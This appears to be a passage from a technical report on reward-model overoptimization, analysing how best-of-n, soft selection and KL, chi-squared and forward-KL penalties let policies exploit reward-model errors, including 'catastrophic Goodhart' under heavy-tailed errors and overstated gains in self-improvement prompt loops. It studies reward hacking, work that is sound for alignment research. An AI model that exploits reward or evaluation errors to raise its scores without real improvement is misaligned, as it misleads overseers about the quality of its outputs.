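which is also the slope of the regression line. The slope is negative if Cov(V, X) < −Var V, that is, if the reward model marks good answers down by more than their real advantage. With Var V = 1, Var X = 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so each unit of proxy gain lowers the true value by a quarter of a unit. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by assuming that the true value varies more than the error. They also construct a heavy-tailed error, one whose extremes become rare more slowly than any exponential,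 that tends to be largest for the worst outputs. Optimization then drives the true value to its minimum.

Two reward models can have the same slope but lose different amounts of true value to their errors. For the earlier reward model with doubled scores, both variances and the covariance equal one, so the slope is ½, the same as with independent noise of equal variance. But the doubled scores rank outputs perfectly, so best-of-16 reaches a proxy score of 3.53 and a true value of 1.77, the most that any selection from 16 draws can achieve. With independent noise, the true value reached only 1.25. In the normal model, the true gain from best-of-n is the correlation between U and V, times the standard deviation of V, times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The correlation is 1 for the doubled scores and 0.71 with independent noise.

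Independence has a special consequence for the KL penalty. Because

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β)·exp(X/β),

the KL-penalized optimum reweights independent true values and errors separately. Its true value is exactly what it would have been had the developers optimized V itself with the same β. The errors use up KL distance without touching the true value, and in the worked example they account for half of the 1.84 nats. So with independent errors the true value never falls as β shrinks, even if the regression curve has falling stretches. In the glitch example, for instance, the share of right answers rises steadily. The argument does require E[exp(X/β)] to be finite, which heavy-tailed errors violate. For lighter-tailed errors, a fall in true value at the KL-penalized optimum requires some dependence between error and true value. Noise that differs between good and bad answers is one form of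 it.

### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs but, instead of always keeping the top-scored one, picks one at random, choosing output i with probability

exp(Uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ/T),

where the temperature T sets how strongly the scores count. At a very high temperature every draw is equally likely, so the method reproduces the reference policy. At a very low one it becomes plain best-of-n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) traces the KL distance between these limits, from zero up to the best-of-n value. For a fixed T and growing n, the method approaches the KL-penalized optimum with β = T, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that the remaining KL divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

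Adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every score and picking the output with the highest noisy score gives the same policy. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) uses this to protect the people whose preferences trained the reward model, since the noise hides any one person's influence on the scores. The noise also limits concentration. With independent normal errors and noise of scale σ, the average error of the chosen output approaches Var X/σ as n grows, whereas under plain best-of-n it keeps growing.

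Limiting the error this way is no benefit in itself. Both methods reweight outputs by score alone, so under the constant exchange rate they lose true value in proportion to the overstatement they avoid. If we add normal noise to the scores in the worked example, with the same variance as the scores themselves, the chosen output averages a proxy score of 1.77 and a true value of 0.88. This is slightly worse than plain best-of-6, although it uses 16 draws, and the overstatement is still half the proxy gain.

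Softer selection helps when expected true reward falls at the highest proxy scores. Khalaf and colleagues created this situation by keeping the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top scores, where they made the true reward fall as the proxy rose. They altered only the top 5% of 60,000 answers, yet soft best-of-n at its best temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from roughly 50 draws onwards. At the best temperature, true reward and score rank have zero covariance under the selected distribution, so finding that temperature requires knowing the true reward of some answers.

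Jain and colleagues compared the two methods with 4,096 draws from a small language model, using four reward models on three sets of questions. The table shows four of their twelve comparisons.

| Questions and reward model | Plain best-of-n, change in accuracy | Noisy selection, change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Oasst | −5.2% | +0.3% |
| GSM8K, Llama | +7.6% | +6.9% |
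| MMLU (exam questions), Llama | −12.7% | +1.9% |
| MMLU, Armo | +8.4% | +3.4% |

Plain best-of-n fell below the reference policy in four of the twelve comparisons. Noisy selection did better than plain best-of-n in all four, but worse in seven of the other eight. This pattern fits the regression-curve account, though several of the differences are within the margin of error.

### The breeder's equation and self-improvement loops

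Animal breeders have long used the constant exchange rate. In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is how far the selected parents exceed the average, h² is the heritable share of the variation, and R is how far their offspring exceed the average. The breeders' h² corresponds to h in this report. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the equation to language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposes four rewrites, scores them on a small set of test questions, and keeps the highest-scoring one if it beats the current instructions.

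In this setting the error comes from having few questions, so adding questions raises h. Hu and Tang checked the equation by measuring each winner's advantage over its round's average on the questions used to select it, then again on separate questions. With 16 selection questions, between 1% and 51% of the measured advantage was real, depending on the model and task. The normal formula predicted the real share with an average error of 0.064, but it overestimated that share where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad.

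Keeping a rewrite only if it scores higher than the current instruction makes the overstatement worse. Suppose a proposal has a true effect of −e and the measurement noise has standard deviation e. The loop accepts the proposal only when the noise exceeds e, and the noise then averages 1.53e, so the log records an average gain of about half of e for a harmful change. This matters in practice because only 4% to 39% of proposals after the first rewrite were improvements.

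In a pre-registered study, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the questions used to select it than on separate questions when there were 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. Existing tools show the same effect. GEPA, a program that optimizes prompts, appeared to gain 38.8 points on a question-classification task when it used 16 validation questions, but the real gain was 19.2 points.

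The equation is less accurate once a loop reuses its questions. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 questions, the average overstatement was 9.1 points against a predicted 9.0. For challengers to an instruction that had won an earlier round, it was 5.2 against a predicted 9.7. Hu and Tang suggest that the current instruction's lucky score acts as a hidden threshold that each new challenger must beat. That may be why none of the stricter acceptance rules they tested (a significance test, a Bayesian threshold and a second round of confirmation) did reliably better over whole runs than keeping whichever instruction scored higher.

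## How do different divergences weight the top scores?

Training with a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by the exponential of its score. Other f-divergences replace the exponential with a different function of the score, which may rise linearly, level off, or climb far faster. The choice of divergence therefore determines how much probability a rare output receives when the reward model overrates it.

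### From a penalty to a weight

Write z(y) for the density ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). The objective E_π[U] − β·D_f(π‖π_ref) is then a sum over outputs of

π_ref(y)·[z(y)·U(y) − β·f(z(y))].

The ratios must average one under π_ref, because the probabilities in π have to sum to one. The standard way to enforce this is to charge a price λ for each unit of probability and then choose every ratio separately, so as to maximize zU − βf(z) − λz. Setting the derivative to zero gives U − λ = βf′(z), and therefore

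π(y)/π_ref(y) = (f′)⁻¹((U(y) − λ)/β).

Since f is convex, f′ and its inverse are increasing, so a higher score gives a higher ratio, except that if f′(0) is finite, all low enough scores give a ratio of exactly zero. Giving those outputs any probability would lower the objective. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) states the result in this general form, including the cut to zero.

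The multiplier λ is the same for every output to a given prompt. Raising it lowers the ratios, so only one value makes the probabilities sum to one, and a simple numerical search can find it. If every score rises by ten points, λ also rises by ten and the policy stays the same, a property that Wu and colleagues use in their analysis. Under the chi-squared penalty, λ is the reference policy's average score, as long as no output has dropped to zero probability. Under the KL penalty, it is β·log E_{π_ref}[exp(U/β)] − β. Under the forward KL penalty, it is always above the highest score.

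For any two outputs a and b that keep some probability, λ cancels:

U(a) − U(b) = β·[f′(z(a)) − f′(z(b))].

Wang and colleagues used this relation to extend direct preference optimization beyond KL. The relation fails for an output with zero probability, because its score could be anything below the cutoff. Huang, Zhan and colleagues therefore add a KL term to the chi-squared penalty to keep every probability above zero. The sum is the mixed chi-squared penalty, with f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z.

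| Penalty | f′(z) | Density ratio at score U | Towards the top scores | At low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | log z + 1 | exp((U − λ)/β − 1) | exponential growth | small, never zero |
| Chi-squared | z − 1 | 1 + (U − λ)/β, or 0 if that is negative | linear growth | zero |
| Mixed chi-squared | z + log z | W(exp((U − λ)/β)) | nearly linear growth | small, never zero |
| Cap of C on the ratio | – | C above a threshold score, 0 below it | flat | zero |
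| Forward KL | −1/z | β/(λ − U) | no ceiling as U nears λ | shrinks slowly |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2z/(1 + z)) | s/(2 − s), with s = exp((U − λ)/β) | no ceiling as s nears 2 | small, never zero |

W is the Lambert function, which solves W·exp(W) = x. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of the two policies with their average, and the table uses Wu and colleagues' scaling. With a cap and no other penalty, outputs exactly at the threshold share the remaining probability.

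### How fast the weight grows

Differentiating U − λ = βf′(z) shows how quickly the ratio responds to the score:

dz/dU = 1/(β·f″(z)).

Under chi-squared, f″ is 1, so each extra point of score adds 1/β to the ratio. Under KL, f″ is 1/z, so the ratio grows at a rate proportional to its size, which makes the growth exponential. Under forward KL, f″ is 1/z², so the ratio grows at a rate proportional to its square and becomes infinite at a finite score, λ.

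All three belong to a family of power divergences, also in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, for which f″(z) = z^(α−2). Chi-squared has α = 2, and KL and forward KL are the limits as α approaches 1 and 0. If λ now stands for the score at which the ratio is one, the density ratio for α above 1 is

[1 + (α − 1)(U − λ)/β]^(1/(α−1)),

or zero where the bracket is negative. With α = 3 the ratio grows only like the square root of the score. For α between 0 and 1 the same formula becomes infinite at a score of λ + β/(1 − α). KL sits on the border, with faster growth than any power of the score but no finite score at which the ratio explodes.

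The mixed penalty grows like KL at small ratios and like chi-squared at large ones. Jensen–Shannon also behaves like KL at small ratios, but its f″ is 1/(z(1 + z)), so it behaves like forward KL at large ones.

These rates also determine how much a scoring mistake changes an output's probability. Suppose the reward model overrates one output by a small amount x, and hold λ fixed. Under KL, the output's probability rises by a fraction x/β, whatever its ratio z. Under chi-squared, the fraction is x/(βz), so the mistake has a smaller proportional effect on outputs whose ratio is already high. Under forward KL, the fraction is xz/β, so the proportional effect is largest for those outputs.

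Wu and colleagues bound the regret of a policy that learns from new comparisons. Their bound contains the largest value of this sensitivity, measured in units of β, which is 1 for KL, below 1 for the mixed penalty, and at least 1 for forward KL. The steeper weights of forward KL therefore make the bound looser, though a looser upper bound does not prove worse performance.

### The price of a rare output

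If a policy puts probability p on an output with reference probability ε, that output adds ε·f(p/ε) to the divergence. Under KL, this term is p·log(p/ε), which grows with the logarithm of the output's rarity, 1/ε. Under chi-squared, it is about p²/(2ε), so for the same p, an output ten times rarer adds about ten times as much.

If the slope f′ levels off at large ratios, the contribution approaches p times the limiting slope as ε shrinks, so making the output rarer soon has little further effect. The limiting slope is log 2 for Jensen–Shannon and zero for forward KL. A forward KL penalty therefore comes almost entirely from the probability that the other outputs lose, and the rare output itself adds almost nothing.

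Suppose there are only two possible outputs, one rare and one common. The relation between their scores determines how much higher the rare output must score before the optimal policy gives it half the probability. The table lists this gap in units of β.

| Penalty | Reference probability 0.1 | 0.001 | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 4.4 | 500 | 500,000 |
| KL | 2.2 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
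| Forward KL | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Each row has its own units, so values are comparable only within a row. Going from one in ten to one in a million raises the required lead more than 100,000-fold under chi-squared and about sixfold under KL. Under forward KL, the required lead rises from 1.6 to 2.0 and then stays there.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, derive similar thresholds for near-total concentration. They study models that train on problems with checkable answers and group the solutions by strategy. To guarantee the best strategy a share of 1 − δ, where ν is its reference probability, it is enough for its reward to lead by

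β·log[(1 − ν)(1 − δ)/(νδ)] under KL, and β·(1 − ν)/δ under forward KL.

Only the KL threshold keeps growing as the reference probability ν shrinks, and the Jensen–Shannon threshold doesn't depend on ν. To reach a 99% share, a strategy with a reference probability of 0.001 needs a lead of 11.5β under KL and about 100β under forward KL. Under forward KL, a rare strategy needs a much larger lead to gain the last few per cent of the probability than to reach half. For a 99% share, the KL threshold exceeds the forward KL one only when ν falls below about 4 × 10⁻⁴², which is far too small to be realistic for a strategy but is ordinary for a single long answer.

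Distributionally robust optimization uses the same mathematics to find the distribution near a forecast that would make costs highest. Replacing the cost with the proxy score gives the problem treated here. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that the convex conjugate of f, whose derivative gives these weights, is infinite above some finite limit exactly when f grows no faster than linearly. *A Multistage Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Water Allocation under Climate Uncertainty* (2020) lists forward KL as Burg entropy, with the conjugate −log(1 − s), which is defined only for s < 1. Its derivative, 1/(1 − s), is the forward KL weight. *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (2026) makes the same distinction, classifying Burg entropy, Hellinger distance and total variation as slow-growing and Pearson's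 chi-squared as faster-growing.

Under total variation, where f(z) = ½|z − 1|, moving a unit of probability from any other output to the top-scored one adds β to the penalty, however rare the top-scored output is. The optimal policy therefore takes all probability from every output that scores more than β below the top, moves it to the top-scored output, and leaves the other probabilities unchanged.

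### Ceilings and floors

When all scores lie within a range R, the weight functions limit the density ratio. The ratios average one, so some output must have a ratio of at most one. Under chi-squared, any two ratios differ by at most R/β (setting negative values to zero only narrows the difference), so no ratio exceeds 1 + R/β. Under KL, any two ratios differ by at most a factor of exp(R/β), so no ratio exceeds exp(R/β).

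Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that the mixed penalty keeps an output's probability between about exp(−R/β) and about 1 + R/β times its reference probability, and that neither bound can be improved by more than a constant factor. The upper bound comes from the chi-squared term and the lower bound from the KL term. With R/β = 10, the upper bound is 11 times the reference probability under the mixed penalty and about 22,000 times under KL. An output with a reference probability of one in a million can then reach at most 0.000011 under the mixed penalty and about 0.02 under KL. With R/β = 20, the same output can reach at most 0.000021 under the mixed penalty but can take almost all the probability under KL.

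These figures use the same β for both penalties. A smaller β would let the mixed penalty reach any given ratio too, but its ceiling rises only in proportion to 1/β, while KL's rises exponentially as β falls.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues give an example in which tuning β cannot make up for the shape of the weighting. A safe answer has reference probability ½ and a true reward of ½. Two rare answers have reference probability 1/(2n) each and true rewards of 1 and 0, but the reward model swaps their rewards. A filler answer with a reward of 0 has the remaining probability. A good policy would choose the safe answer, so β has to be small enough to suppress the filler and large enough to limit the probability of the bad rare answer.

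With n = 1,000, the KL-penalized optimum gives the safe answer at most 94% of the probability, which it reaches at β ≈ 0.145. A smaller β shifts probability to the rare bad answer, and a larger β leaves too much on the filler. The mixed penalty with β = 0.05 gives the safe answer 99.4%, whereas the KL penalty at the same β would give the bad answer 96%.

Forward KL has the opposite guarantee to chi-squared. Multiplying the relation λ − U = β/z by π and summing over outputs gives λ = β + E_π[U], so λ is at most β above the highest score. The lowest possible ratio is therefore

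β/(β + R) = 1/(1 + R/β).

With forward KL, an output's probability is always at least this fraction of its reference probability. With chi-squared, it is at most the reference probability divided by the same fraction. KL limits the ratio of an output's probability to its reference probability on both sides, between exp(−R/β) and exp(R/β), but both limits are loose.

### Three outputs at the same proxy score

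In a hypothetical example, three outputs have reference probabilities 0.899, 0.1 and 0.001, proxy scores 0, 1 and 2, and true values 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores the first two correctly and the rare third output three points too high. Under the reference policy, the average proxy score is 0.102 and the average true value is 0.099.

We now choose β separately for each penalty so that the optimal policy's average proxy score is 1.22. In the last column, the rare output's true value is 3 instead of −1, and everything else is the same.

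| Penalty | β | Common output | Middle output | Rare output | True value, rare output worth −1 | True value, rare output worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.0047 | 0 | 0.780 | 0.220 | 0.56 | 1.44 |
| KL | 0.25 | 0.097 | 0.586 | 0.317 | 0.27 | 1.54 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1.54 | 0.336 | 0.109 | 0.556 | −0.45 | 1.78 |
| Forward KL | 0.78 | 0.351 | 0.078 | 0.571 | −0.49 | 1.79 |

The chi-squared row is easy to check by hand. The common output has zero probability, so the other two probabilities sum to one. The average score of 1.22 is then one plus the rare output's probability, which must be 0.22. The density ratios are 0.78/0.1 = 7.8 and 0.22/0.001 = 220, and since the two scores differ by one point, 1/β is the difference between the ratios, 212.2. The weight at a score of 0 would be 7.8 − 212.2, which is negative, so the formula sets the common output's probability to zero.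 The mixed penalty gives the same row to three decimals.

For forward KL, λ is β plus the average score, or about 2.0014. The rare output's score is about 0.00137 below λ, so its density ratio is 0.781/0.00137, or about 571.

Write v for the rare output's true value. Because the reward model is right about the other two outputs, every policy with a proxy score of 1.22 has a true value of

1.22 + (v − 2)·π(rare).

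If v is below 2, the reward model overrates the rare output, and the policy with the least probability on it does best. If v is above 2, the ranking of the policies reverses. At v = 2, the scores are correct and the four penalties tie. The ranking of best-of-16 and the KL-penalized policy similarly reversed between the concave and convex regression curves.

The divergences rank in the same order at an average proxy score of 0.5 as at 1.22. With the rare output again worth −1, the true values at 0.5 are 0.47 under chi-squared, 0.40 under KL and −0.03 under forward KL. Comparing policies at the same KL distance from the reference policy also changes little. The KL-penalized policy in the table is 2.65 nats away, and the chi-squared policy at that distance has a true value of 0.65.

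Someone with access to the true values could also choose the best β for each penalty. Chi-squared then reaches a true value of 0.96, KL 0.49 and forward KL 0.16. Chi-squared reaches the highest value because it can move nearly all the common output's probability to the middle output while the rare output still has only 2%. Under forward KL, the rare output gains a substantial share before the middle one has gained much.

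But the example favors chi-squared because its only error is at the very top of the scale, on an output that the reference policy almost never produces. The last column shows the downside of the same caution when the rare output really is good. A developer can't tell from the scores alone which column applies.

### Is a "mass-covering" penalty safer?

Forward KL is often considered the gentler way to keep a model near its starting point. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) calls it mass-covering because it penalizes a policy for missing any of the reference distribution's solutions, and compares its effect to continual rehearsal of what the model already knows. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes it the same way. However, covering the reference policy's outputs does not necessarily keep a policy from heavily exploiting the reward model's errors.

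The floor of 1/(1 + R/β) makes the first half of this intuition precise. In the three-output example, the common output keeps 39% of its original probability under forward KL, 11% under KL, and none under chi-squared.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because keeping the old outputs places no limit on where the remaining probability goes. A policy could halve the probability of every reference output and put the freed half on any single output. Its forward KL divergence would be at most log 2, about 0.69, even if the reference policy had a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing that output. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) presents this freedom as an advantage. Its penalty applies to single tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time, and only when the policy discards plausible ones, so the policy can explore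 beyond them.

Forward KL gives little protection even when the rare output is much rarer. Suppose the rare output's reference probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion, the common output gains the difference, and each β stays as in the table. Forward KL still gives the rare output 57% of the probability, while KL gives it about five in ten million and chi-squared about two in ten million.

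As the top-scored output becomes ever rarer, forward KL leaves it with a share of

1 − β·E_{π_ref}[1/(U_max − U)],

where the average runs over the other outputs, whenever this quantity is positive. In the example, the share stays above zero for any β below about 1.8. A larger β would remove the danger, but it would also hold the true gains to almost nothing, as the best achievable value of 0.16 suggests.

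Covering the reference policy can even make the exploitation worse at a given proxy score. In the three-output example, an average score of 1.22 requires

π(rare) = 0.22 + π(common).

Each unit of probability that the penalty preserves on the low-scoring common output therefore requires another unit on the rare one to keep the average up. Adding a KL term to forward KL only partly fixes this. Wu and colleagues study that sum, f(z) = z log z − log z, whose weights grow exponentially at the top, as KL's do. In the example, the sum gives the rare output 47%, less than forward KL alone but more than KL alone, and the true value is −0.20.

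These are exact optima, and a training run may never find a one-in-a-billion output. A model has to sample an output before its score can influence training, so the difficulty of finding rare outputs gives some protection that the forward KL penalty does not. This protection weakens during training, because each step towards an overrated kind of answer makes similar answers easier to sample. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the forward and reverse KL optima for language models to see whether they are interchangeable, and the weight functions show how different they can be once the model can sample rare outputs.

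Forward KL does protect against the opposite mistake, in which the reward model underrates something the reference policy already does well. Suppose the rare output's score of 2 is correct, but the common output, which scored 0, is really worth 1. At the same proxy score of 1.22, the true value is 1.57 under forward KL, 1.32 under KL and 1.22 under chi-squared, which gives the common output no probability.

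*The Choice of Divergence* also bases its case for rehearsal on training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer. High scores are much less likely to be mistaken there, and losing alternative ways of solving a problem is the greater danger. With a learned reward model, overrated outputs are concentrated among the highest scores, and forward KL does the least to keep probability away from them.

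## How much error can a policy collect within a fixed divergence budget?

The penalties differ in how heavily they penalize rare outputs, so they also differ in how much error they let a policy collect. Suppose a developer accepts any policy whose divergence from π_ref stays within a budget. The worst such policy favors overrated outputs regardless of their true value. If we shift the scores so that the errors average zero under π_ref, the scores overstate this policy's value by E_π[X]. The table gives the maximum of E_π[X] under each penalty.

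| Budget | Condition on the errors under π_ref | Limit on collected error |
|---|---|---|
| KL | sub-Gaussian with scale σ | σ√(2·KL) |
| Chi-squared | finite variance σ² | σ√(2·χ²) |
| Density ratio of at most M | finite mean absolute error | M·E\|X\| |
| Forward KL | unbounded errors | no limit |

Sub-Gaussian errors have extreme values at least as rare as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In the second row, χ² is the chi-squared divergence, defined with a factor of ½.

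### The KL limit

The KL limit follows from the closed form of the KL-penalized optimum. If a policy maximizes E_π[tX] − KL(π‖π_ref) for some t > 0, the highest value it can reach is log E_{π_ref}[exp(tX)]. Every policy therefore satisfies

t·E_π[X] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_{π_ref}[exp(tX)].

For sub-Gaussian errors, the last term is by definition at most σ²t²/2. Dividing by t gives E_π[X] ≤ KL/t + σ²t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2·KL). The same algebra produced the √(2 log n) bound on the highest of n normal estimates.

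A policy can reach this limit exactly when errors are normally distributed. In the earlier example with unit variances, a policy can collect an error of up to 1.92 within a budget of 1.84 nats. The KL-penalized policy collected only 1.35 because some of its divergence went toward increasing true value.

Slightly heavier tails allow much more error within the same budget. If errors follow an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation of one, raising their mean from 1 to m requires at least m − 1 − log m nats, so 1.84 nats can now raise the mean error by up to 3.3. With a large budget, each further nat adds up to about one more unit of error, whereas with normal errors each further nat adds less than the one before.

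### Chi-squared and a cap on the ratio

Write z for the density ratio. Since the errors average zero under π_ref, the collected error is E_{π_ref}[(z − 1)X]. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

E_π[X] ≤ √(E_{π_ref}[(z − 1)²])·√(E_{π_ref}[X²]) = σ√(2·χ²).

The argument uses only the variance of the errors. The two sides are equal when z − 1 is proportional to X, so the worst policy's weights are linear in the error, with the same form as those of the chi-squared optimum.

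Laidlaw and colleagues use this inequality to guarantee a minimum true gain. Let r be the correlation between proxy score and true value under π_ref, and measure each in its own standard deviations. The part of the score that true value does not account for has variance 1 − r², and

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·2χ²))/r.

The guaranteed gain can be far below the actual gain. If true values and errors are independent and normal with unit variance, r is 0.71. Best-of-4 then has a guaranteed true gain of 0.32 and an actual one of 0.73. For best-of-16, the guaranteed gain is −0.20, so improvement isn't guaranteed, although the actual gain is 1.25. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive guarantee. Computing the guarantee also requires an estimate of r, which means measuring the true value of some reference outputs.

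A cap on the density ratio needs the weakest condition. If no output becomes more than M times as likely, then

E_π[X] ≤ E_{π_ref}[z·|X|] ≤ M·E_{π_ref}[|X|].

Best-of-n satisfies such a cap with M = n, so its collected error is finite whenever the mean absolute error is. The exact worst case is the average of the largest 1/M of the errors, which is usually far below the bound. For normal errors with standard deviation σ and M = 10, the worst case is 1.75σ, while the bound is 8.0σ.

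### Why forward KL gives no limit

In the earlier example, a policy halved the probability of every reference output and put the freed half on a single one. The same construction works if the policy moves any share p instead of half. The forward KL divergence is then at most −log(1 − p), and the collected error is p times the error of the output that receives the freed probability. With p = 0.01, the divergence is at most 0.0101 nats, and an output overrated by a million points adds 10,000 to the average error. If the errors have no upper bound, the collected error has none either, even when the errors are normal and a KL budget would have limited it.

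When errors are bounded, Pinsker's inequality limits the error a policy can collect to R·√(D/2), where R is the difference between the largest and smallest errors and D is the KL divergence in either direction. This limit becomes less useful as R grows.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

A KL limit does not bound the error a policy can collect when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if exp(tx)·P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. Power laws and the log-normal distribution are examples. Their Theorem 1 shows that if a heavy-tailed distribution has a finite mean, then for any target mean and any positive KL budget, some other distribution reaches that mean within that budget.

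The proof constructs the distribution. Choose a threshold t and scale up everything above it, by one common factor, until it has total probability c/t. Then scale down the rest to compensate. The moved probability lands on values above t, so the mean rises by about c or more. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t)·log[(c/t)/P(X > t)].

With a heavy tail, −log P(X > t) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence needed per unit of error goes to zero as t grows.

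Suppose P(X > t) = t⁻³ for t ≥ 1. These errors average 1.5 and have a variance of 0.75. Take t = 1,000 and c = 1. The reference policy exceeds the threshold once in a billion outputs, and the new policy does so once in a thousand. The KL divergence is

0.001·log(10⁶) + 0.999·log(0.999) ≈ 0.0138 − 0.0010 = 0.0128 nats.

The chi-squared divergence comes almost entirely from the rare outputs, whose density ratio is a million, and which contribute ½·10⁻⁹·(10⁶)² = 500. The values above the threshold all exceed 1,000, so the mean must rise by at least about 1. With this distribution, it rises by 1.5.

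| Threshold t | Rise in mean error | KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.34 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 1.48 | 0.082 | 0.010 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.013 | 0.0010 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 0.000027 | 0.0000010 | 500,000 |

A policy that goes further into the tail needs less KL and forward KL divergence to collect the same error, but more chi-squared divergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz limit, any policy that achieves a rise of 1.5 has a chi-squared divergence of at least 1.5. The weights z = 2X − 2 reach that minimum.

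The rise in the mean can also grow while the KL divergence shrinks. If the policy moves a probability of t^(−0.8) instead of 1/t beyond t, the mean rises by about 24 at t = 10⁶, with a divergence of 0.0005 nats. At t = 10¹⁵, the mean rises by 1,500, with a divergence of less than a ten-billionth of a nat.

A chi-squared budget also fails to limit the mean error if the error X has infinite variance. If P(X > t) = t^(−1.5), moving a probability of 1/t to outputs with error above t = 10⁶ raises the mean error by 3 but adds only about 0.0005 to the chi-squared divergence. A cap on the density ratio still limits the mean error, because the mean absolute error is finite.

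### What happens to true value

Theorem 2 is the counterpart for light tails, meaning tails that are not heavy. A fixed KL budget limits how much the mean can rise, and this limit goes to zero as the budget does. The sub-Gaussian formula quantifies the limit.

Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models. A language model writes one token at a time, so a suitable choice of next-token probabilities can produce any distribution over finished texts. The reward depends only on the finished text, so scaling up the probability of every text that scores above the threshold by the same factor requires no more KL divergence than scaling up the probabilities of those scores did in Theorem 1.

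Together the theorems give the result that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If true value is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy score heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy score, almost no KL divergence, and a true value no better than the reference policy's. If true value is normal with a standard deviation of one, a policy's mean true value at 0.0128 nats can differ from the reference policy's by at most 0.16 in either direction. The errors are therefore amplified in the first sense, because the proxy score can overstate true value without limit, but the optimization leaves the outputs about as good as before.

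When scores are heavy-tailed, raising β does not give the penalized objective a maximum, because E_{π_ref}[exp(U/β)] is infinite for every β.

A larger KL budget does not determine a policy's true value. A policy could reach an arbitrarily high proxy score by using nearly all of the budget on better answers and the rest on enormous errors, but it could also do so without improving its answers at all. Kwa and colleagues expect training to end up nearer the second case. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors, and how severe those errors are. Once the proxy score is large, lowering quality is a better way to make room in the budget for more severe errors than exploiting errors less often. The argument is informal, and they present it as a guess.

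### Light tails and independence

Theorem 4 covers the favourable case, in which error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. The true value of the KL-penalized optimum then grows without limit as β goes to zero. This fits the earlier result that independent errors do not change the optimum's true value.

The theorem needs a slightly stronger condition than light tails. Exponential tails count as light, but if the errors have an exponential tail of scale b, E[exp(X/β)] is infinite when β ≤ b, so no optimum exists. With normal true values, the average true value can rise by at most Var V/b before β reaches b. With normal errors, the expectation is finite for every β > 0.

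Theorems 5 and 6 show that the split between heavy and light tails also occurs without a KL penalty. They replace the penalty with a threshold t, keeping only outputs that score at least t, and describe what happens as t rises. A cap on the density ratio produces this same policy. Both theorems assume independence.

Theorem 5 assumes that the errors are subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent subexponential draws is large, the cause is nearly always one extreme draw. If true value has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, its average among the kept outputs returns to the reference average as t grows, because a very high score then nearly always comes from the error and is not evidence of quality. Theorem 6 assumes that the error tail falls faster than any exponential and that true value has no upper limit. Under these conditions,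 the average true value of the kept outputs grows without limit as t grows.

A cap on the ratio therefore limits the collected error at each M without guaranteeing that a higher M brings better outputs.

Gui and colleagues fill in the case between the two theorems, for bounded true value and independent errors. As scores become extreme, the average true value depends on how fast the error's log-density falls:

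- With normal errors the fall keeps steepening, and the average approaches the highest possible true value.
- With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, the slope is constant and the average levels off. If half of all answers are right (V = 1) and half wrong (V = 0), and the errors have scale 1, it levels off at 73% right.
- With Student-t, Pareto or log-normal errors the slope fades to zero, and the average returns to 50%.

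True value starts to fall back sooner when the errors have heavier tails. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 512 draws, using Student-t errors, which have heavier tails at fewer degrees of freedom. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, true value peaked and then fell at all six levels of correlation they tried. With 30, it was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually fall.

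Kwa and colleagues ran similar simulations with up to 65,536 draws. They set the standard deviation of true value to twice that of the error whenever the error's standard deviation was finite. With normal errors, true value kept rising as the number of draws increased. With log-normal or Student-t errors, it peaked at around a hundred to a thousand draws in five of six settings and at around 100,000 in the sixth. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which has an infinite mean, selection never clearly improved on a random draw.

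### The tails of real reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of at most 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the written texts were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might belong to a heavy tail.

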